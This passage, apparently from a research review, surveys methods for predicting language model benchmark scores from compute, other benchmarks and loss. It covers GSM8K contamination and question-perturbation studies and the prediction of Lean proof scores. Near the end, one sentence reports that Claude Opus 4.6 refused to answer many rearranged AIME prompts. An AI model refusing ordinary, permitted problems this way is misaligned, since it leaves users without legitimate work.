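The formula, fitted to models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 operations, predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. GSM8K had the largest error, at 5.6 points, while two benchmarks of short programs had errors of 1.7 and 1.5 points.

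In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of about 1.5 points, against roughly 4.5 for two-step methods like the one Bhagia and colleagues used. The two-step curves often fitted the small models well but extrapolated badly. Bhagia and colleagues, however, found that predicting accuracy in two steps worked better than in one on MMLU and HellaSwag, so the best method may depend on the task and the models.

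Krajewski and colleagues' low errors are consistent with Lourie and colleagues' count, because Krajewski's team kept the training recipe fixed, chose twelve widely used benchmarks and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. They also extrapolated much less far than Bhagia and colleagues did. Together, these results suggest that a developer can often predict its own next model's performance fairly well, while someone who picks an arbitrary task and a public collection of models should expect an irregular curve.

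### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Performance on multiple-choice tasks is hard to predict, even though the scoring is simple. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer choices. They studied five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the stages of scoring.

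On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to the text of each option and gets the mark if the correct option has the highest. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the incorrect options, but training loss mainly reflects how the probability of the correct one changes with scale.

Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the correct one. A model that assigns 0.4 to the correct option is right if three wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one wrong option has 0.6. The score can therefore fall even when the correct option becomes more likely. In a hypothetical example, a small model assigns 0.10 to the correct option and 0.05 to each wrong one, so it answers correctly. A larger model assigns 0.30 to the correct option but 0.35 to a tempting wrong one, so the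 score on that question falls from 1 to 0 even though the correct option is three times as likely.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, only about 40 percent of questions passed that threshold. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the share further.

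Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them is close to beating the right answer. They suggest predicting the probability of every option on every question, but did not show that this works. For any given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

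GSM8K questions have no list of options, so this explanation applies less directly to them. A model that gives only its most likely answer is still correct only when the right answer is more probable than any wrong one, but there are many possible wrong answers instead of three. Lean proofs differ from both because the checker accepts any valid proof of the theorem. Evidence about multiple-choice curves may therefore be a poor guide to how predictable either task is.

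### Apparent sudden jumps

Sudden jumps in ability are the hardest case for a forecaster, because the small models give almost no warning. Some jumps appear only because long answers are scored as right or wrong, as with the p^n relation. Krajewski and colleagues' formula shows that a perfectly regular law can look abrupt too. Suppose a model scores 20 percent at some level of compute and another scores 50 percent with ten times as much. That sets α at about 0.37, and the formula then gives the following scores:

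| Compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

Extending a straight line through the first two models' scores gives a prediction of about 5 percent for the third, which actually scores 20. A line through the third and fourth gives 80 percent for the fifth, which is close to its actual score. Straight-line predictions are least accurate at the bottom of the curve, where MATH was in 2021.

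A better formula would not have made the MATH forecast accurate, though. The same kind of power law, fitted to the two GPT-2 scores with parameters in place of compute, still predicts that a model needs more than 10^23 parameters to reach 40 percent. Changes in training and reasoning mattered far more than the shape of the curve.

The format of a question can also produce a jump. Bhagia and colleagues scored their tasks by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, and even small models made measurable progress. When a model sees all the options and must reply with a letter, it does no better than chance until it has several billion parameters. Models may learn something about the answers long before they can use this format, and a forecaster who looked only at letter replies would miss that.

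### When extrapolation works

A forecast for the same task is most reliable when several things hold:

- The small models already do clearly better than chance. Epoch AI and Krajewski and colleagues both found that predictions were poor below this point, which comes at a different level of compute for each task.
- The new model is not too much larger. An error of a few points is realistic for ten times the compute, but a prediction over a factor of a million needs far stronger evidence.
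- The score covers many questions, and preferably many tasks, so that chance errors are small.
- The answer format, the number of attempts and the available tools stay the same. In August 2023, for example, GPT-4 reached 84.3 percent on MATH with a tool for running code, a result that Steinhardt's forecasting questions excluded.
- The training data and methods stay the same.

Experiments by Krajewski and colleagues show how much the last condition matters. Their main training data included 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematical reasoning. When they trained a second set of models only on general web text, the curves for general knowledge and common sense remained regular, but scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance. A developer who switched to web text alone would see almost no sign in the other curves that GSM8K scores would be poor.

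Their tests and those of Bhagia and colleagues also stop at pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with substantial further training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues warn that such training can change benchmark scores and may require different formulas. A curve that accurately predicts the scores of pretrained models could therefore badly underestimate those of finished models.

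The first condition is especially hard to meet for Lean proofs, because small general-purpose models prove so few theorems that a forecaster may have only zeros to fit. This is a good reason to look for an easier task whose scores start rising earlier, and word problems are an obvious candidate. But the forecaster then has to know how strongly scores on the two tasks are correlated.

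## How well results on some tasks predict results on others

Forecasting a model's proof score from its word-problem score requires a conversion formula, and researchers have developed several kinds since 2024. Most use results from many tasks because the quirks of individual benchmarks then partly cancel out.

### Predicting a score from several benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead of training their own. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval. Their method has three steps:

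1. A principal component analysis reduces each model's benchmark scores to three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, which together account for about 97 percent of the variance. S₁ alone accounts for nearly 80 percent and is close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks. S₂ emphasises mathematics and code, and S₃ mainly code.
2. Within each family, these numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Each family has its own line, because some families get more ability out of the same compute.
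3. An S-shaped logistic curve converts the three numbers into a score Y on the target task:

Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

Here the βs and α are constants fitted to models that have already attempted the target task.

The second step could in principle forecast the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet. But in their tests, Ruan and colleagues used the stronger models' real benchmark scores as inputs. The tests therefore show how well a finished model's results on some tasks predict its result on another, which is easier than forecasting from compute alone.

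One of their targets was GSM8K. They removed it from the inputs and fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2. Because S₁, S₂ and S₃ are weighted sums of benchmark scores, one can write the fitted formula directly in terms of those scores:

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-Challenge + 2.58 HumanEval + 1.75 TruthfulQA + 0.96 Winogrande − 0.10 HellaSwag − 2.39 XWinograd − 4.77

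Y is the share of GSM8K problems a model solves when it writes out its steps, and each benchmark's name stands for a score between 0 and 1. For example, the largest Llama 2 scored 0.70 on MMLU, 0.67 on ARC-Challenge and 0.30 on HumanEval. When its other four scores are included, the right-hand side comes to 0.42, so the predicted GSM8K score is 60 percent. Liu and colleagues list a score of 56.8 percent for this model, which took ten times as much compute as any model used in the fit.

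The other targets included four tasks on which abilities had seemed to appear suddenly: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Predictions from benchmark scores were much more accurate than predictions from compute, often even when the models in the fit did only slightly better than chance. On two benchmarks of agentic work, the method accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and, on one of them, Claude 2. But the researchers had held back only the top tenth of models from the fit, so they had very few to test the predictions on. When they held back the top fifth on one of these benchmarks, the predictions were somewhat too low.

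Ruan and colleagues guarded against overfitting by publishing their formulas in May 2024 and testing them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were reasonably accurate, though those for GSM8K without written steps were slightly off.

The fitted weights don't necessarily reflect what a task requires. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight, 34.27, is for XWinograd, a set of pronoun puzzles in several languages. A ten-point gain on XWinograd would raise a predicted subtraction score from 50 percent to 97 percent. Scores on the input benchmarks rise and fall together, so very different weights can fit the same models about equally well. The formula may still predict scores for similar models, but it isn't evidence that training on pronoun puzzles will improve subtraction.

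### A test on 19 kinds of puzzle

Kearns also used the BIG-Bench Hard scores to test this method. For each of the 19 kinds of puzzle, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 and fitted the link to the held-out puzzle on the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models. The test was to predict the scores of the top 20 percent. Kearns measured errors on a stretched scale similar to log odds:

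| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Parameter count only | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 |
| Kearns's own method | 1.16 |

Using scores on other puzzles therefore reduced the squared error by nearly 60 percent compared with using size alone, but accuracy varied widely between puzzles. The error was only 0.09 for questions about penguins in a table and 0.10 for those about coloured objects. Both puzzles involve recalling facts from a list, and their scores correlate at 0.93, so each predicts the other very well. For a puzzle called Web of Lies, whose scores correlate only weakly with some of the others, the error was 5.50, not far below the 7.08 from size alone.

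The method therefore works best when the inputs include results on a task similar to the target. Word problems are probably not the most similar task to Lean proofs, which have much in common with computer programs. The puzzle tests also used about 3,500 target scores for each fit, far more than a forecaster is likely to have for a Lean benchmark.

Kearns's own method addresses construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. As in factor analysis, Kearns added an error term for each benchmark so that quirks such as an unusual answer format would not count as ability. Kearns also let the estimated abilities depend on the logarithm of the parameter count.

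This is a sensible correction, but the evidence for it is weak. The improvement in prediction was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single puzzle about sequences of events accounted for about 70 percent of it. Kearns also reports that the new method breaks up a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for model size, with the largest factor's share of the common variance falling from 72 to 41 percent. But the share was also 41 percent in a version that used the same stretched scores without parameter count, so stretching the scores seems to have caused the drop.

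### One scale for models and benchmarks

Observational scaling laws work best when nearly every model has a score on every input benchmark. Published results are much patchier, because developers stop using old benchmarks as models approach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale:

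score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the capability needed to score 50 percent.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

The formula is close to the one that testing companies use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It puts two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They fixed the zero point and the units by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

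This method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI now calculates the index from 41 benchmarks and also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering.

As an invented example, suppose a word-problem benchmark has a difficulty of 1.0 and a slope of 4, while a Lean benchmark has a difficulty of 2.8 and a slope of 3. The formula gives these scores:

| Capability | Word problems | Lean proofs |
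|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69% | 0.8% |
| 1.6 | 92% | 2.7% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 8.3% |
| 2.4 | 99.6% | 23% |
| 2.8 | 99.9% | 50% |

Given each benchmark's difficulty and slope, one can predict a model's proof score from its word-problem score. A model that solves 92 percent of the word problems has a capability of 1.6 and should prove 2.7 percent of the theorems. The prediction becomes less reliable when word-problem scores are near the maximum. As capability rises from 2.4 to 2.8, the proof score more than doubles, but the word-problem score rises by only 0.3 percentage points, or about four questions on GSM8K.

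### How accurate the single scale is

Across all the benchmarks, the mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line worked about equally well, including in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hide a tenth of the scores and predict them from the rest. But the hidden scores usually come from benchmarks that many other models have been tested on, so cross-validation mostly measures how well the method fills gaps in a table, which is easier than predicting scores on a new benchmark.

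The formula also fits better on benchmarks with more scores. On average, it accounted for 81 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

Some of the errors differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have different priorities. A forecaster predicting proof scores could therefore look at the developer's earlier results on proofs and adjust the forecast if those results were consistently above or below the curve.

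Another check suggests that such specialisation has limited effects. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which major developers had publicly reported results with those on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals less than three months of progress. The result fits the view that a single general ability drives most scores, although developers may also practise on benchmarks that they don't report.

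Ho and colleagues also tried to predict time horizon, a measure outside the index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variance. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75 percent, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent.

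This is a good result for a target that played no part in estimating capability. But the split was random, so for most test models the fit probably included both older and newer models. Part of the relationship may therefore just reflect newer models doing better on both measures.

### What the first scores on a new benchmark reveal

To use the single scale for theorem proving, a forecaster needs the Lean benchmark's difficulty and slope. The formula treats these as separate unknowns for each benchmark, so the forecaster can't work them out from other benchmarks and must use results from models that have attempted the proofs.

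A single score is not enough. Suppose a model with a capability of 1.6 proves 2.7 percent of the theorems. All of the following combinations fit that result exactly, but they imply very different scores for a model with a capability of 2.4:

| Slope | Difficulty | Score at 1.6 | Score at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.7% | 77% |

A second model would provide the second equation needed to solve for the two unknowns if scores contained no chance error. But real benchmarks are small, so their scores do contain it. Suppose models with capabilities of 1.6 and 2.0 are expected to prove 2.7 and 8.3 percent of theorems, and the benchmark has 100 theorems. If the models prove 3 and 8, the forecast for a model with a capability of 2.4 is about 20 percent, close to the true 23. But they might easily prove 1 and 10, which gives a forecast of 55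 percent, or 5 and 6, which gives 7 percent.

Using more models or larger benchmarks reduces this error, but a wide spread of scores helps most. The best evidence comes from models on the steep part of the curve, where a small difference in capability makes a large difference in the score. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet.

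### Four abilities instead of one

A single scale can't represent a model that is good at mathematics and bad at office work for its general level. A 2026 extension of the formula therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and gives each benchmark a weight for each ability:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The weights a₁ to a₄ set how much each ability matters on the benchmark, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and c is the score from random guessing. The data include results from people as well as AI models. The four abilities that emerged were solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and answering the kinds of questions in older benchmarks. FrontierMath draws mainly on the scientific ability.

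This version predicted left-out scores better than a single ability did, but it was much harder to fit. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until its developers added further assumptions. For example, they assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new releases in a line of models tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four runs out of ten ranked the human groups differently on agentic work.

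The extension also makes a new benchmark harder to fit, because a forecaster has to estimate four weights and a difficulty, instead of one slope and one difficulty, from the first few proof scores. Using the weights of a similar benchmark would help, but only if the forecaster already knows which benchmark is similar.

Adding up the abilities may also be wrong for proofs, because it lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. A model with excellent mathematical ideas but no knowledge of Lean could not write a proof in Lean. The developers tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but the fit did not converge.

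### Predicting one loss from another

Scores on hard tasks can stay at zero while a model improves, so some researchers have tried to predict loss instead. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues studied how loss on one collection of text relates to loss on another.

The formula they used follows from two ordinary scaling curves. Suppose a developer trains one series of models on data set 0 and a matching series on data set 1, with the same sizes and amounts of text. If both losses follow power laws in compute C, then

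L₀ = E₀ + aC^(−b) and L₁ = E₁ + cC^(−d)

Solving the first equation for C and substituting the result into the second gives

L₁ = E₁ + K(L₀ − E₀)^κ, where κ = d/b and K = c/a^κ

This is a power law between the two removable losses, which are the parts of the losses above the floors E₀ and E₁. If κ is 1, halving the removable loss on one data set also halves it on the other.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the relation on six data sets, including general web text, mathematical text and computer code. On each, they trained 88 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, then one model with 3.3 billion parameters, using about 20 times the compute of the largest earlier runs. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted the losses of the large models well. The exponent κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so halving the removable loss on one data set corresponded to a 46 to 54 percent reduction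 on another.

Such a close relation makes it possible to study new data with little compute. After training only eight small models on a new data set, the researchers could translate an existing scaling curve and account for about 99 percent of the variance in loss across all 88 models. A new curve fitted to those eight models alone accounted for between 45 and 98 percent, depending on the data set.

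A model's gains on one kind of text carry over less well to a kind it has hardly seen in training. For models trained on web text with little or no code, further improvements on web text brought smaller and smaller gains on code. The fitted curves suggest that even unlimited training of this kind would leave these models worse at predicting code than models trained on it directly. The same could be true of Lean, which is also code and makes up a tiny part of most training text.

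Multiple-choice tests showed the opposite curvature. As training loss fell, the loss on the correct answers often fell faster and faster. To see how well one can forecast this loss, the researchers predicted it for the large models trained on five of the data sets. They used eight small models trained on the new data and the results of a large model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual loss:

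| Test | From the FineWeb-Edu model's training loss | From its loss on the same test | From compute, using only the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| MMLU humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% |

Training loss usually predicted results better than loss on the same test did, probably because it averages over far more text and is therefore less noisy. But it was only modestly better than a simple curve based on compute, and slightly worse on the science and mathematics questions.

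A 10 percent error in predicted loss can also cause a much larger percentage error in the predicted chance of writing a particular proof. If a model has an average loss of 0.04 per token on a correct proof of 100 tokens, its chance of writing exactly that proof is e^(−4), or 1.8 percent. The chance falls to 1.2 percent if the loss is 10 percent higher and rises to 2.7 percent if it is 10 percent lower. The true success rate may be considerably higher in every case, because Lean accepts any valid proof, not only the one used to measure the loss.

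### Same loss, same abilities, if the data stay the same

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a lower loss on general text always brings the same improvement on other tasks if the pretraining data stay fixed. Two models trained on the same data and with the same loss then have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or the way they divide text into tokens.

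Lourie and colleagues compared two language model designs that apply normalisation, a stabilising step, at different points in each layer. When they plotted accuracy on several easy tests, including ARC-Easy, against pretraining loss, both designs followed the same trend.

With fixed training data, a model's loss determines both its word-problem score and its proof score. Each word-problem score between the floor and the ceiling therefore corresponds to one proof score, apart from noise. A developer could train a series of models on one mixture of text and plot one score against the other. The resulting curve should also hold for the next model trained on that mixture, even if the two tasks have little in common.

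The curve relating scores on one task to scores on another shifts when the training data change. Liu and colleagues' small models beat much larger general models on GSM8K after training on synthetic word problems, but nobody would expect them to prove more theorems. Training on more Lean proofs would shift the curve the other way, as Nemotron-3-Nano's results suggest. Because developers keep changing their data and adding reinforcement learning, a single curve is much more useful within one series of experiments than across the models that companies release.

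Lourie and colleagues limit their advice in a similar way. They recommend small experiments for improving a model's design while the data stay fixed, and warn that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability. They are also cautious about extrapolating even loss curves. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and got an accurate one only when they searched 256 combinations. Separate estimates based on 128 runs each agreed well near the data but differed widely on the loss at which the curve levels off.

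That uncertainty also affects loss-to-loss prediction, which needs an estimated floor for each data set. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that errors in these floors cause many of their failed predictions, and would cause more in predictions that extrapolate beyond 20 times the compute.

### When every model scores zero

To predict a proof score by any of these methods, a forecaster needs proof scores from several models, with enough of them clearly above zero and below the maximum. For this reason, when Ruan and colleagues extended their tests to a harder set of benchmarks, they left out IFEval and MuSR, on which no open model scored above a trivial level. For MATH, they had to include models trained with more compute in the fit to get enough useful scores.

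Suppose that three models with capabilities of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 each fail to prove any of 100 theorems. Two invented Lean benchmarks show how little this reveals about a model with a capability of 2.8:

| | Slope 10, difficulty 2.5 | Slope 3, difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 2.0 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Chance that this model proves none of 100 | 51% | 99% |
| Expected score at capability 2.8 | 95% | 0.1% |

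Both benchmarks could easily produce three zeros, even though the next model would prove nearly everything on one and nearly nothing on the other. Statistical software may still estimate a difficulty and a slope from such data. Ho and colleagues, for instance, add a small penalty on extreme values to their fit. When every score is zero, the estimates depend more on that penalty than on the scores.

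Allowing many attempts per theorem can help, since rare successes then count towards the score and a proof checker can mark every attempt automatically. Researchers could also add easier theorems that weaker models can prove, or measure a model's loss on known proofs, which can fall long before the model completes a proof itself. They would still need some successful proofs to learn how these measurements relate to the score they want to predict.

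More word-problem results can help measure each model's capability more accurately, at least until scores approach 100 percent. They can't replace those proofs, because they don't show how capable a model must be to prove the theorems.

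## What a grade-school arithmetic score measures

A model can score higher on GSM8K because it is more capable, because its training data contained the test questions, or because its developer trained it on many similar questions. Anyone who predicts proof scores from these word-problem scores assumes the first cause. Since 2024, researchers have tried to separate the causes by altering the questions and retesting models. Most of the models they tested are now old, and the strongest recent ones handle altered questions much better.

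### New questions in the same style

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checks GSM8K scores for contamination using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new questions. People wrote 2,108 candidates without help from language models, aiming for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K. Other people solved each candidate without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded candidates for which the two answers differed. The team also removed questions until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

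The new questions seem to match the GSM8K questions well. People shown four GSM8K questions and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, barely more than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new questions or 4.1 from GSM8K.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions. Phi and Mistral models did worse at nearly every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed a weaker form of this pattern. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time did about equally well on both tests. With tests of this size, chance can produce a gap of almost 4 points for a model that solves half the questions, so consistent drops within a family are stronger evidence of a real difference than any single result.

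Memorised questions probably explain only part of the drop. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Llemma had almost no drop, even though its training data contained a few GSM8K questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar questions, or chose whichever version of their model did best on benchmarks.

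A small drop on new questions doesn't prove that a strong model has memorised nothing. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the old questions without memorisation and has memorised the answers to a random share m. Memorisation then adds m(1 − a) to its score. If m is 25 percent, that is 7.5 points for a model that can solve 70 percent of the questions, but only 1.25 points for one that can solve 95 percent. GSM1k does show that the leading models could solve new grade-school problems, whether or not they had seen the old ones. Even Phi-2, which did 6 points worse on the new questions, solved more than half of them.

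### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made longer versions with two extra clauses, and versions with an added detail that doesn't affect the answer. These are the scores of six of their 25 models, in percent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
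|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically.

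In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov doubted that new names and numbers had made most of the models worse. They pointed out that each original score came from only 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's score of 87 percent, for instance, has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 79 to 92 percent, which just includes its score on the altered questions. When they tested each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the altered questions, and Llama3-8B did significantly better. Across all the models, they found weak evidence of a decline.

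They also noticed that the altered questions could contain larger numbers. In one template, a total of 62 toys became a number between 100 and 500. They estimated that this would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 86.6 to 82.1 percent, even if it set up the problem perfectly. Its score actually fell by 5.9 points across all the templates.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that ordinary sampling error is the wrong standard, because someone who understands a simple problem should solve every version of it. They accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions. But arithmetic errors seem to explain only part of the drops in their data. Gemma2-9B's written calculations were 98.9 percent correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the altered questions. If each problem took four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by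 about 2 points, but its score fell by 8.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a significant change in 8. In 4 of those, the change was no longer significant after they adjusted for the size of the numbers. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code to do the arithmetic, so it could apparently set up the altered problems. But for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

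Arithmetic slips matter for a forecast if the model must also do arithmetic without a tool in the target task. If a tool does the calculations, a model like Phi-2 may do better than its word-problem score suggests.

### Longer problems and irrelevant details

The extra clauses separated the models much more clearly. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call, which takes four calculations. Adding another price change and a discount brings it to eight. If this doubling is typical and errors are independent, a model's success rate on the longer problems should be the square of its rate on the shorter ones. That predicts 90 percent for GPT-4o, which scored 88, but 84 percent for GPT-4o mini, which scored 72, and 63 percent for Gemma2-9B, which scored 42. The longer problems must have been harder for the smaller models in some other way too. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview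 scored 94 percent, above the predicted 86.

Adding irrelevant details caused the largest drops, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that these drops were significant for every model. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Asked how many kiwis Oliver has, o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones.

The models may have reasoned badly, or they may have guessed that the question wouldn't mention the small kiwis unless they mattered. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) compared these explanations using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. The new questions lowered scores about as much as the originals had. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added detail might reasonably affect the answer,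 which left 117. On these, the drop was at most 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The result for GPT-4o is especially informative because that model lost 32 points in the original test. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points, and the filter may have kept the details that are easiest to ignore. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the questions, and its judgments about which details were irrelevant often differed from GPT-5.5's. The drop was close to zero with either model's selection.

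Other recent tests found that altering problems had little effect on most of the strongest models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 GSM8K problems in several ways, and only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the problems included distracting material. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition. GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, but two smaller open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost about half, largely because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts.

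### Two problems in a row

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined GSM8K questions in pairs, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. If a model solves a share S₁ of the opening questions and S₂ of the follow-up questions when it gets them separately, it should solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. A model that solves 90 percent of each should solve 81 percent of the pairs. Most models fell short of this, especially small ones. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points:

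| Family | Larger or costlier model | Smaller or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4o: 1.1 | 4o mini: 14.2 |
| Gemini | 1.5 Pro: 5.8 | 1.5 Flash: 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B: 4.9 | 8B: 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B: 18.0 | 9B: 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72B: 2.6 | 7B: 21.9 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more than 80 percent of the competition problems in MATH but less than 60 percent of these pairs of grade-school questions. Some models failed opening questions that they could solve alone, apparently because the extra text distracted them. Some also did worse on the follow-up question even after solving the opening one. Contamination was probably not the main cause, because most models did about as well on questions with a changed number as on the originals.

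The models saw eight worked examples and mostly followed the pairs' unusual format, so the format probably wasn't what made the pairs harder. However, Llama3-8B solved 69 percent more pairs when it wrote code instead of prose, while the 70B version solved only 2 percent more. A small model's shortfall therefore depends partly on how it has to write its solutions.

Newer models seem more likely to recover from a mistake partway through a solution. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted a mathematical error in a partly written solution. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on average, but by only 7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3 percent for Qwen3-235B. This is only indirect evidence about paired questions, because the models didn't make the errors themselves.

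### Familiarity with the kind of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for practice on problems like a benchmark's own, and consider it legitimate. To measure its effect, they compared 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They fitted this curve:

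A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is accuracy, and C is pretraining compute.
- c is the point on the logarithmic compute scale where scores start to rise, and α is the slope after that.
- r is the score from random guessing.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

They chose November 2023 because around then developers began to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining data. On GSM8K, θ was 19 points. After they trained every model on the same collection of about 600,000 mathematics problems, θ fell to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. The curve also accounted for 96 percent of the variance, up from 90 percent. When they gave this kind of training only to copies of the older models, the copies beat the originals by 22 points.

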